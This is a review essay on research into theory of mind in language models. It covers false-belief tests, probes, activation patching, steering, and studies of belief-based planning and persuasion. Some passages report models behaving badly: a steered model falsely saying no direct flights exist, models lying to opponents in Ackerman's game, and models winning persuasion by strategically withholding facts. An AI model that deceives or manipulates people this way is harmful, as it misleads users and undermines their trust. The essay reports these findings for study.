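| True belief, "thinks" | Little change | Rises |

Most of the changes are what one would expect if the vector carries the effect of the word "thinks". In a story that never uses the word, adding the vector makes the model more likely to name the start location, which raises accuracy if the character is mistaken and lowers it if she isn't. The exception is the false-belief story that already contains "thinks", where adding the vector also lowers accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that repeating the same information may disrupt the model when it is already doing well.

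The experiment shows that the wording affects the model's answers through a direction in its activations. But this direction does not represent what a particular character believes. If it did, strengthening it should make the model more accurate on true beliefs as well as false ones. The paired sentences also differ in more than the verb, since one is about where the object is and the other about where the character will get it from. The vector may therefore contain other information too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that further tests, such as factual questions about the stories, could help rule out side effects of the intervention.

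### When the ability appears in pretraining

OLMo 2's developers published many checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of each model, so researchers can track how its answers change during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared false-belief reasoning with grammar, which they measured using BLiMP, a test of 67 kinds of linguistic pattern built from pairs of sentences. OLMo 2 passed 80% on BLiMP after reading 0.05% of its training data, but did better than chance on the false-belief task only after reading 12.5%.

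Those percentages imply that the false-belief task took 250 times as much text as grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give a factor of 25, which would be correct if grammar had taken 0.5% of the data. In an appendix, they report that the model mastered grammar within 25 billion tokens and needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief stories, which fits either factor. On any of these figures, the false-belief task took more than ten times as much text.

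The models also retained the grammar they had learned, while their scores on the stories fluctuated. The 7-billion-parameter model became less accurate on false beliefs during training. By the end of pretraining, it almost always named the object's real location when the story used "goes", which explains both its perfect score on those controls and its 4.2% score on the matching false-belief stories.

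False-belief reasoning seems to require both a large model and a lot of training text. Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2, trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens, with the older Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion. Pythia stayed at chance even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, improved little despite its 4 trillion tokens. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did improve, but only late in training. The two families also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison does not isolate the amount of text. But Pythia's training ended after about as much text as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had processed when it began to score reliably above chance, so too little text is a plausible reason for Pythia's failure.

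The 13-billion-parameter model's answers changed quickly near the end of pretraining. It got better at false-belief stories with "goes" while getting worse at true-belief stories with "thinks". In both cases it had become more likely to name the start location, so part of what looks like a new ability is a growing tendency to assume the character is mistaken. The change also appears in the log odds, so it isn't only a result of scoring answers as right or wrong, as some reported jumps are. But Rivière and colleagues chose checkpoints that are increasingly far apart as training goes on, so a change between two late checkpoints may have taken a long stretch of text.

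They also asked the 13-billion model simpler questions about the same stories, such as where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, and who moved it. The model generally learned to answer these before it did well on the false-belief task, which makes sense because working out who knows about an event requires knowing what happened. The exception was the question of who had put the object in its first location. The model tended to name the person who moved it later. In the story about the wine, it answered correctly that the wine had been in the garage, but not that David had put it there. A model that worked out David's belief from what David did and saw should have answered that question easily.

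### What post-training changes

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn et al., 2023) suggested that instruction tuning might be important. Base models mostly failed its tests, while instruction-tuned GPT models often did better than children. The paper proposed that instruction tuning rewards a model for cooperative communication, which requires taking the other person and the context into account.

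The newer results suggest that instruction tuning plays a smaller role. The base version of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was among the best of the 41 models Trott and colleagues tested, so pretraining alone can produce whatever ability its score reflects. Some of the difference between the studies may come from reading the answer from the model's probabilities, because a base model then doesn't need to understand that it should answer a question. Giving instruction-tuned models a direct question instead of an unfinished sentence raised their average from 59.4% to 62%, but it did not help the best ones.

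Post-training changes how models answer particular kinds of story. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested OLMo 2 after each training stage. Instruction tuning and tuning on human preferences helped the smaller models somewhat with false beliefs, and the largest model gained least. Accuracy on true beliefs mostly stayed the same, but fell sharply in the 32-billion-parameter model, and in the 1-billion model when the story used "goes". Rivière and colleagues also found a clear gain in the 13-billion model on false-belief stories with "goes". These stories are the most informative because the model can't use "thinks" as a hint. If accuracy on the matching true-belief stories holds steady, as it largely does in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results, such a gain means that the model's answers depend more on what the character saw.

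Across the 17 models, versions trained for reasoning showed a stronger bias than base models. They did particularly badly on false-belief stories with "goes", and also lost accuracy on true beliefs. But the researchers read each answer from the probability of the next word, so these models could not write out their reasoning. The finding concerns their first guess and is compatible with reasoning models succeeding on most altered stories when they do write out their steps.

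Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward theory of mind directly, but the 7-billion-parameter model in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* improved only on the kinds of test it was trained on. One set of questions ranged from a character's belief about a fact to beliefs nested four levels deep. Before training, the model did much worse on the four-level questions than on the simplest ones. After training on the first three levels, it answered 94% of the four-level questions correctly, despite not having trained on them, but only 73% of the simplest. A model that had learned to reason about beliefs would be unlikely to do best on the most deeply nested ones.

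The trained models scored between 57% and 62% on a collection held out of training, compared with 59% for the untrained model when it wrote out its reasoning. Training on one collection lowered the score on another from 27% to 14.5%. These results may not hold for larger models or more varied training.

### Is it a side effect of learning?

Base models provide the clearest evidence that sensitivity to other people's beliefs is, to some extent, a side effect of learning to predict language. They were trained only to predict text, and some of them make predictions that depend on what a character saw.

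It is less certain how far the models had to go beyond their training text. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo's training data and found it unlikely that the models had memorised the test, although for the pretraining data they could only check an index of web pages. The searches cannot rule out that the models learned the general pattern of such stories from the Sally and Anne story, and they suspect that the 32-billion-parameter model did. They suggest training a model on text without the classic false-belief stories. If that model still took account of what characters saw, it could not have learned to do so from those stories.

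All three studies also use the same twelve scenarios, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of false belief and no evidence about desires or feelings.

The models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026 and were trained on less varied tasks. Trott and colleagues left out the best commercial models because too little is disclosed about their training, but expect that such models might do better. The OLMo 2 results do not settle what happens at larger sizes, because they show two trends that would lead to different outcomes. If models keep taking more account of what characters see, the largest should pass both kinds of story. If the tendency to assume a mistake grows faster, they will keep failing the controls while their scores on false beliefs look perfect.

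## What inside a model keeps track of other people's beliefs?

A model that tracks what characters saw should differ internally from one that relies on a shortcut, even if both get the same test scores. If a model tracks Maxi's belief, its activations should differ consistently between the story where he is away and the one where he watches. Changing the part that differs should also change where the model says he will look.

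### Reading information and changing it

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has no influence on the model's answers. Kendiukhov explains that a powerful probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself from cruder information, or by memorising its training examples. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only add up weighted activations.

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations. In activation patching, they save the activations at one point in the network while the model reads the story in which Maxi is away. They then substitute the saved activations at the same point while the model reads the story in which he watches. If the answer switches from the green cupboard to the blue one, those activations influence the answer. Researchers can also damage activations during a story the model normally gets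 right, to see whether it still answers correctly.

An intervention can change a model's answer without acting on a representation of anyone's beliefs. The "think" vector, for example, shifted OLMo 2's answers but did not represent what any particular character believed. Interventions are stronger evidence of belief tracking when a theory predicts which new answer they will produce.

### What Noor believes and what is true

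In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) combined probes with interventions. They used stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. They gave Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the story followed by a statement about the pitcher. They then trained linear probes on each attention head to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. They treated the first as the model's own belief.

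| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | It contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate on held-out examples. Noor's belief depends on the combination of what she saw and what the statement says. A linear probe that received those two facts separately could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%, so these heads had probably already combined them.

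Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads that their probes read best:

new activation = old activation + α · σ · θ,

where θ is the direction a probe had found, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α is the strength of the intervention. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about characters' beliefs, for Mistral and for a DeepSeek model of the same size. The last column counts scenarios in which the model got both the true-belief and the false-belief version right, which a model guessing between the two options would do 25% of the time.

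| Model | Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral | "The character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral | "It is untrue" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral | "The character believes it, and it is untrue" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | Random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
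| DeepSeek | "The character believes it, and it is untrue" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

In the third row, probes could read the character's belief from some attention heads, but pushing the activations along that direction barely affected the answers. A successful probe therefore doesn't show by itself that the model uses the information the probe finds. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about what was true masked the belief's effect. Pushing along the direction that combined the character's belief with the truth changed the answers much more.

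Mistral got both versions of a story right almost twice as often, so its improvement was more than a general shift toward assuming that Noor was mistaken. The researchers applied the same direction to every story, which gave the model no information about whether Noor had seen the swap. Mistral must already have had some of that information and made too little use of it. DeepSeek's results are less impressive, because it improved on false beliefs but got worse on true ones, and it got both right no more often than before.

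The direction also worked on related tasks, though less well. When Mistral had to predict what the character would do, the direction raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 40%. When Mistral had to infer the belief from the character's action, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

### The lookback mechanism

Zhu and colleagues found where information about beliefs is available, but not how the model computes it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation in the instruction-tuned, 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. In one of the stories used, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when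 asked what he believes the cup contains. Llama 3 got 95% of such questions right.

The researchers propose that the model uses lookbacks, which work like cloakroom tickets. One copy of the number stays with the coat and the other goes with its owner, and matching the two retrieves the coat. In the story about Bob and Carla, the steps are:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all first. The marks for characters and containers are in place in layers 20 to 34 of the network's 80.
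2. It copies the marks for Bob and the bottle to the word "beer", which also carries its own mark as the first drink. This binds the three together by about layers 33 to 38.
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, copies of their marks reach the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "beer" and retrieves the mark "first drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses that mark to retrieve the word "beer", which the model gives as its answer.

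Prakash and colleagues tested the last step with pairs of stories. In the original story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so the right answer was tea, the first drink. The researchers took the activations at the last token of the other story's prompt and patched them into the original's. Patching after layer 56 made the model answer "tea". Patching between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer to both questions. The theory had predicted this, because at that stage the patched activations should contain only the mark "first drink". The results were consistent across 80 such pairs.

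Another lookback handles what characters can see. Adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" to the story should change Bob's belief about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers patched in activations from a story with such a sentence. Patching only the sentence's activations changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching only those of the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In between, the answer changed only when both were patched together. This would be expected if the model matches two copies of a mark between layers 24 and 31, since patching just one copy would create a mismatch. The match probably retrieves the mark of the character being observed, though this is less certain.

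These experiments are good evidence against simple shortcuts, such as reacting to the word "thinks", but weaker evidence that the model has a concept of belief. The prompt stated that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe, so the model did not have to supply that rule itself. The stories also contain no false beliefs, since Bob, for example, either knows what is in Carla's cup or has no belief about it.

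The mechanism may not be specific to minds either. Earlier studies found that models use similar marks to match objects with their attributes. The model may therefore track beliefs the same way it tracks other facts in a text, by recording who did what and who could see it. It could then follow the rule of naming the place where Maxi last saw his chocolate, which gives the right answer on both the false-belief story and its control.

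### Do lookbacks appear in other stories and models?

Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so it is not limited to one model or size. But they chose these models for answering more than 80% of the questions correctly, and examined only stories that the models got right, so the experiments don't show what happens in a model that fails. Most smaller models struggled. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got 35% right when the characters could not see each other and 9% when the story said who could see whom.

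When the stories had three characters, all three large models still succeeded if no character could see another, and Qwen2.5 used the same lookbacks. None of the models reliably solved the stories that said who could see whom. The general binding mechanism therefore extended to a longer story more readily than the part that handles other people's perceptions.

The researchers also tested Llama 3 on the BigToM stories, which do involve false beliefs. Patching had similar effects in similar layers; for instance, the mark for the right answer appeared in layers 33 to 51, compared with 34 to 52 in the simpler stories. But the model stored the information in different directions of its activations. A probe or steering vector built on one set of stories may therefore fail on another even if the model solves both in the same way. Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary because the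 BigToM stories are too complex for some of the tests.

Both sets of stories state what the characters see. The stories that models fail on often leave the reader to infer it, as when Sam picks up a transparent bag. If a model's lookback starts from a sentence about who sees what, it may have nothing to retrieve when that sentence is missing. Keller and Eisenmann report that models do better on such stories when researchers spell out what the transparency implies, which would fit this explanation. Patching a model's activations as it reads the transparent-bag story would test it.

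### Damaging a few parameters

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed a model's parameters rather than its activations. To estimate how much each parameter matters for false-belief stories and their controls, they averaged its squared gradient, which measures how sharply the model's error responds to a small change in that parameter. They left unchanged the parameters that also mattered for ordinary web text, and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value. This changed at most 0.005% of the parameters.

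The test used tasks from Kosinski's 2024 article, scored question by question. The average score fell from 62% to 49% for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and from 67% to 43% for the base version of Qwen2.5 (7 billion). Random changes to the same number of parameters had almost no effect. The drops are probably exaggerated, because the researchers tried 25 settings for each model and reported the most harmful one. Even under its most harmful setting, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 stayed at 38%.

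These results do not show that the parameters store a theory of mind, because damaging them also impaired other abilities. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 73% to 51% even on stories in which the character knew the truth because someone had told them about the move. Most of the damaged models did worse on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and at repeating a passage word for word. Llama 3's loss on Wikipedia text rose by about 0.19 nats per token. A model that had only stopped tracking beliefs would show a much smaller increase, because few words in an encyclopedia depend on what someone mistakenly believes.

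Wu and colleagues trace the damage to how these models track word order. Before attention compares two tokens' vectors, the models rotate each vector by an angle that depends on its token's position, so how well the tokens match depends partly on how far apart they are. The sensitive parameters feed into the most strongly activated components of those vectors. Changing these parameters shifts attention to the wrong tokens, sometimes to punctuation. Jamba, which does not use this rotation, scored 62% before the change and 63% after.

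A model that can't track where words appear in a text will do badly on Maxi's story and on copying a paragraph. The damage might lower scores by disrupting lookbacks, which depend on attention finding the right earlier token, but neither study tested this. The experiment shows that the altered parameters are necessary for good scores in some models, but not that their function is to represent beliefs.

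### Does a model represent the person it is talking to?

A chatbot's user usually doesn't say what they know or want. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked inside the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes on thousands of conversations in which language models had played users with these traits.

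They trained two kinds of probe on the model's activations. For the reading probes, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another trait) to the end of a conversation and took the activations there. For the control probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's last message, just before the model responds. They then steered the model along each probe's direction while it answered 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. An intervention succeeded if GPT-4 could tell which of two answers came from steering toward, for example, an older adult rather than an adolescent. Random guessing would be right half the time.

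| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe: accuracy (%) | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Reading probe: successful interventions (%) | 90 | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Control probe: accuracy (%) | 96 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Control probe: successful interventions (%) | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The reading probes identified the user's traits slightly better, but the control probes were better at changing the model's answers. The direction that best reveals a piece of information is therefore not always the one that most affects what the model does.

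Some effects were harmful. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

The interventions show that a representation related to the user can change the answer. They don't show how accurately the model judges real people, because the training conversations reflect how language models portray a teenager or a person with little schooling. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary gender category after finding, among other problems, that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. Estimating someone's age is also far from having a theory of mind, which would require tracking what that person believes and wants as the conversation goes on. Kwon's probes come closer, because they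 could distinguish whether someone wanted recognition or an evaluation.

*CoSToM* looks for the beliefs, desires and intentions of people in dialogue transcripts, not those of the model's own user. In one set of dialogues, two people negotiate over food, water and firewood. A second copy of Llama 3 8B received only the activations from one layer of the first and had to predict how much each person wanted each item. For one of the two negotiators, its predictions were right 37% of the time with activations from layer 0, 41% with layer 2 and 2% with layer 24.

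The researchers conclude that the early layers hold most of the information about mental states, whereas Zhu and colleagues found it in the middle layers. The difference may come from the methods. Activations from the earliest layers are still close to the words, and a full copy of the model can infer from those words what the speakers want. A linear probe can't, so it succeeds only at layers where the model has already inferred this. The copy may also do poorly on later layers because it can't interpret their activations, even if they contain the information.

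## Do models use what they infer about minds when they act?

A language model that can answer questions about someone's beliefs may still ignore those beliefs when it decides what to do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap". For example, a model can answer "the blue cupboard" when asked where Maxi thinks his chocolate is. If Maxi instead tells the model he is going to fetch his chocolate, a helpful reply would warn him that it has moved, but the model has to work out that his belief matters without being asked about it.

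### Three questions about one story

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured the gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the reader has to work out that Mary can't see into the can. Each story comes with three questions:

- Does Mary know about the mould? (No.)
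- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The answers to the last two questions depend on the answer to the first. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether that is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
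| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-4o almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, yet it usually called her purchase unreasonable. Its score of 15% is far below what guessing would produce, so the model was probably judging her by what the reader knows. It made the same mistake in its written reasoning about another story, in which a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that contains a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

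Reminding a model of its own answer about what Mary knew helped more than telling it to think step by step. The reminder raised GPT-4o's score for predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 82.8%, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 62.8%. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for judging behaviour rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%. Much of the problem, then, was that the models did not bring up the relevant fact unless asked about it.

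The gap may be smaller than the table suggests, because SimpleToM has no true-belief control. The main character is unaware of the hidden fact in every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would score 100% on the first question. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a bad outcome even if Mary could not have known. Still, Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three kinds of question more consistently than the models did.

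*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) looked for a similar failure in conversation. In its simulated scenes, one character says something like "Can you open the window?" and the model chooses what the listener does next. If only the listener knows that the handle is broken, the question is a request, and the listener should explain the problem. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open the window. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window will open despite the broken handle.

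GPT-4o-mini often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. But it is a small model from 2024, and some of the expected answers depend on fine judgments about what a speaker means.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model can also predict someone's behaviour correctly but fail to respond sensibly. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict a partner literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to that partner functional theory of mind. They argue that most tests measure only prediction, although adaptation is usually what matters when a model deals with others.

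Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Suppose an opponent always plays rock, and a win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A player who predicts rock every time but picks its own moves at random will earn an average of

(1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0,

while one who always answers with paper will earn 1 point per round. Both predict the opponent perfectly. The reverse can happen too, because a player might discover by trial and error that paper wins without ever predicting the opponent's move.

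Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games of this kind against very simple partners. They found that models could predict a partner's actions well but adapt to them poorly, and could also adapt well while predicting poorly.

### Does GPT-4o have one theory or several?

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's predictions of what a person will do fit its explanations of what a person has done.

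In their simple task, a man named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and Jason has a belief about what is in each. He likes both fruits or only one of them. The researchers gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and asked which container Jason would open.

Walking takes effort, so Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket does. That is the case in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so "the box" is the right answer 85% of the time. A model of human reasoning fit GPT-4o's answers better than a rule that always chose the box, and better than versions of the model that left out beliefs, desires or effort. On this task alone, GPT-4o appeared to reason about Jason much as a person would.

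The logically equivalent task takes place at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The character can't speak the language and has only beliefs about what kind of film each one is. Waiting replaces walking, and each case corresponds to one in the fruit task. GPT-4o's answers still matched the full model of human reasoning best, but less closely than in the fruit task. The next best match was a version of that model that left out beliefs.

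The researchers then compared GPT-4o's answers to corresponding cases in the two settings. If it used the same account of behaviour in both, the correlation should be close to 1, but for predicted actions it was 0.48. They also gave GPT-4o an action and asked it to infer the missing mental states. The correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when GPT-4o had to infer both together. Its conclusions about Jason's taste in fruit were therefore almost useless for predicting its conclusions about the corresponding taste in films.

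The figure for desires may be low partly because seeing Jason open the nearby box reveals little about what he likes. He would open it in 23 of the 27 combinations, so a model has to rely on its prior expectations, which may reasonably differ between fruit and films. Ninety minutes of waiting may also seem a greater burden than 50 steps.

These objections have less force against the third part of the study, which compared GPT-4o's predictions with its explanations within a single setting. Suppose Jason believes that the box contains only oranges and the basket only apples. A model might give him a 90% chance of crossing the room if he likes only apples, and 5% if he likes only oranges or likes both. If the three possibilities were equally likely beforehand and Jason crosses the room, Bayes' rule gives

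*P*(likes only apples | crosses) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90.

A consistent model should therefore be about 90% sure that he likes only apples. GPT-4o's inferences did not follow from its own predictions in this way, with either fruit or films. GPT-4o also fell short of a more lenient standard, which required only that the mental states it inferred would lead it to predict the action it was explaining. A model with a strange theory of human behaviour could meet this standard if it used the theory consistently.

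Muchovej and colleagues ran these tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to perform similarly but left open whether later ones would develop a consistent theory. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models by having them act, but neither repeated the comparison between predictions and explanations.

### Ask, tell or pass

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) placed each model in a story as one of the players. The model and a teammate compete against two opponents in a room with containers. People come and go, and objects move. The game then announces who must name the contents of a certain container, with one point for a correct answer. Before that person answers, the model may ask someone what is in the container, tell someone what is in it, or pass. Asking and telling each reduce the score by half a point.

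If the teammate has missed a move, the player should spend half a point to tell her the current contents, because her correct answer will earn a full point. If she already believes the truth, telling her wastes half a point. If an opponent has to answer, the player should keep quiet or lie. If the player must answer after leaving the room while others stayed behind, the contents may have changed, so the player should ask the teammate.

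Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When the models had to choose without first writing out their reasoning, those from before mid-2025 did no better than guessing. More recent ones reached the level of ten human players in judging what a teammate knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect on everything, including recognising what they themselves did not know.

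A player who leaves the room could have a good reason not to ask. If the chance that the contents are unchanged is *p*, passing earns *p* points on average, while asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Passing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.5, and the game's rules don't specify *p*. But two control experiments suggest this is not the main reason the models fail.

In one control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, keeping the rules and payoffs the same. Accuracy rose from 53% to 92% on choices that depended on the player's own knowledge, and from 64% to 97% on choices that depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false. The models could act well on what people knew or believed when those facts were listed for them.

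In the other control, six models read the original stories and answered questions about them instead of acting. They correctly stated a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time, but were right about their own knowledge only 61.5% of the time. As with GPT-4o and Mary, the models could state the relevant fact about a teammate's belief when asked, but often did not use it when choosing an action. By contrast, they often failed to recognise their own ignorance even when asked.

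The models' most common mistake was sharing information unnecessarily. Without written reasoning, they tended to inform whoever had to answer, even an opponent or a teammate who already knew. Written reasoning helped most by stopping this. It also made models more willing to lie to opponents and better at choosing when a lie was worth half a point. The latest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in the study lied less than their predecessors.

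To test whether models were tracking beliefs, Ackerman made some stories longer. Models without written reasoning scored about the same when the added events changed nobody's beliefs, but lower when the added events changed what people believed. This fits the idea that the models update a record of who knows what, and makes it less likely that the length of the stories confused them.

### Producing a belief by moving people and objects

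Sally ends up with a false belief because she leaves the room before Anne moves the marble. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to arrange such events themselves. The goal might be for Olivia to believe the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it could succeed by having Olivia see the machine in the kitchen, sending her away, and then moving it to the lobby. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved what one character believes about another's belief.

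Each task also had a question-and-answer version. Slater and colleagues generated a story in which events produced the required beliefs, then asked the model about each belief. The model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages below, calculated from the study's counts, cover the 440 tasks that involved at least one false belief.

| Model | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs |
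|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |

The first three models showed a large gap between answering and acting, but GPT-5 showed none. GPT-5 was the only model to do better than the 40 human participants, whose performance varied less between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. The participants had first passed two easy tasks and worked by dragging objects and characters on a screen. Both people and models were less successful at producing false beliefs than true ones.

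Of the 102 tasks whose questions GPT-5 answered incorrectly, it still produced the required beliefs in 74 when it had to act. One possible reason is that a model can choose a simple sequence of events when it acts, but has to follow whatever sequence the story contains when it answers questions. Slater and colleagues suggest another reason, that developers increasingly train models to act as agents.

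The result weakens the general claim that models can describe beliefs but cannot plan around them. It does not show that GPT-5 understands beliefs as causes, because a planner could succeed by following the rule that people believe what they last saw. The characters also obey every instruction and have no aims of their own. Planning would be harder if a person didn't want to leave the room, or if the model first had to find out what the person believed.

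### Choosing what to reveal

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a persuasion game in which the hard part is finding out what the listener believes and wants. A persuader tries to get the listener to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, for example how fast AI develops, how safe it is and how much the public trusts it. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the listener knows only five.

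Suppose the persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A, but the listener prefers C. The listener wants AI to be safe and to develop quickly. She would choose A if she learned that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if she also learned about the advantages of B, she would prefer B to both. The persuader therefore has to reveal those two facts and withhold the rest, which requires knowing what she values and what she has already heard.

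In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore and colleagues compared how well people and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, persuade a listener. In some games the persuader could see what the listener knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to ask. The listener was a program that always chose the best proposal given its information, a person playing an assigned role, or a person with their own opinions. The table shows the percentage of games in which the persuader succeeded.

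| Listener | Knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6 | 29 |
| Program | Visible | 65 | 22 |
| Person in a role | Hidden | 51 | 34 |
| Person in a role | Visible | 66 | 35 |
| Person with own opinions | Hidden | 43 | 37 |
| Person with own opinions | Visible | 94 | 54 |

Against the program, o3 succeeded about two-thirds of the time when it was shown what the listener knew and valued, but almost never when it had to find this out itself. A persuader who revealed facts at random would succeed in about 7.5% of games. When the information was hidden, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. o3 could plan with information it was given about the listener, but it either did not gather enough of that information itself or did not use what it gathered.

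Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 has only an associative theory of mind, not a causal one, but they acknowledge other explanations. These include o3's weakness at planning over several steps and the unnatural behaviour of the program, which answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information. GPT-5's results in Slater and colleagues' room experiment make it less likely that newer models are generally unable to plan around beliefs, but GPT-5 did not have to discover anyone's values in that experiment.

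o3 did much better with human listeners than with the program. When it could not see what role-playing listeners knew and valued, it asked only 0.4 questions per game but succeeded 51% of the time. The facts it revealed would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. Unlike the program, people could volunteer what they wanted, and they sometimes chose the persuader's proposal when it seemed no worse for them than the alternatives. So o3 could persuade people without the planning needed to persuade the program.

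### Does persuasion require a model of the listener?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion on a much larger scale, with 18,978 conversations. British participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with a person or an AI system. The AI systems included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours each.

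Debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI moved it 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers did no better than the debaters, and none of the 275 individual persuaders reliably beat the AI average. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. But in a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

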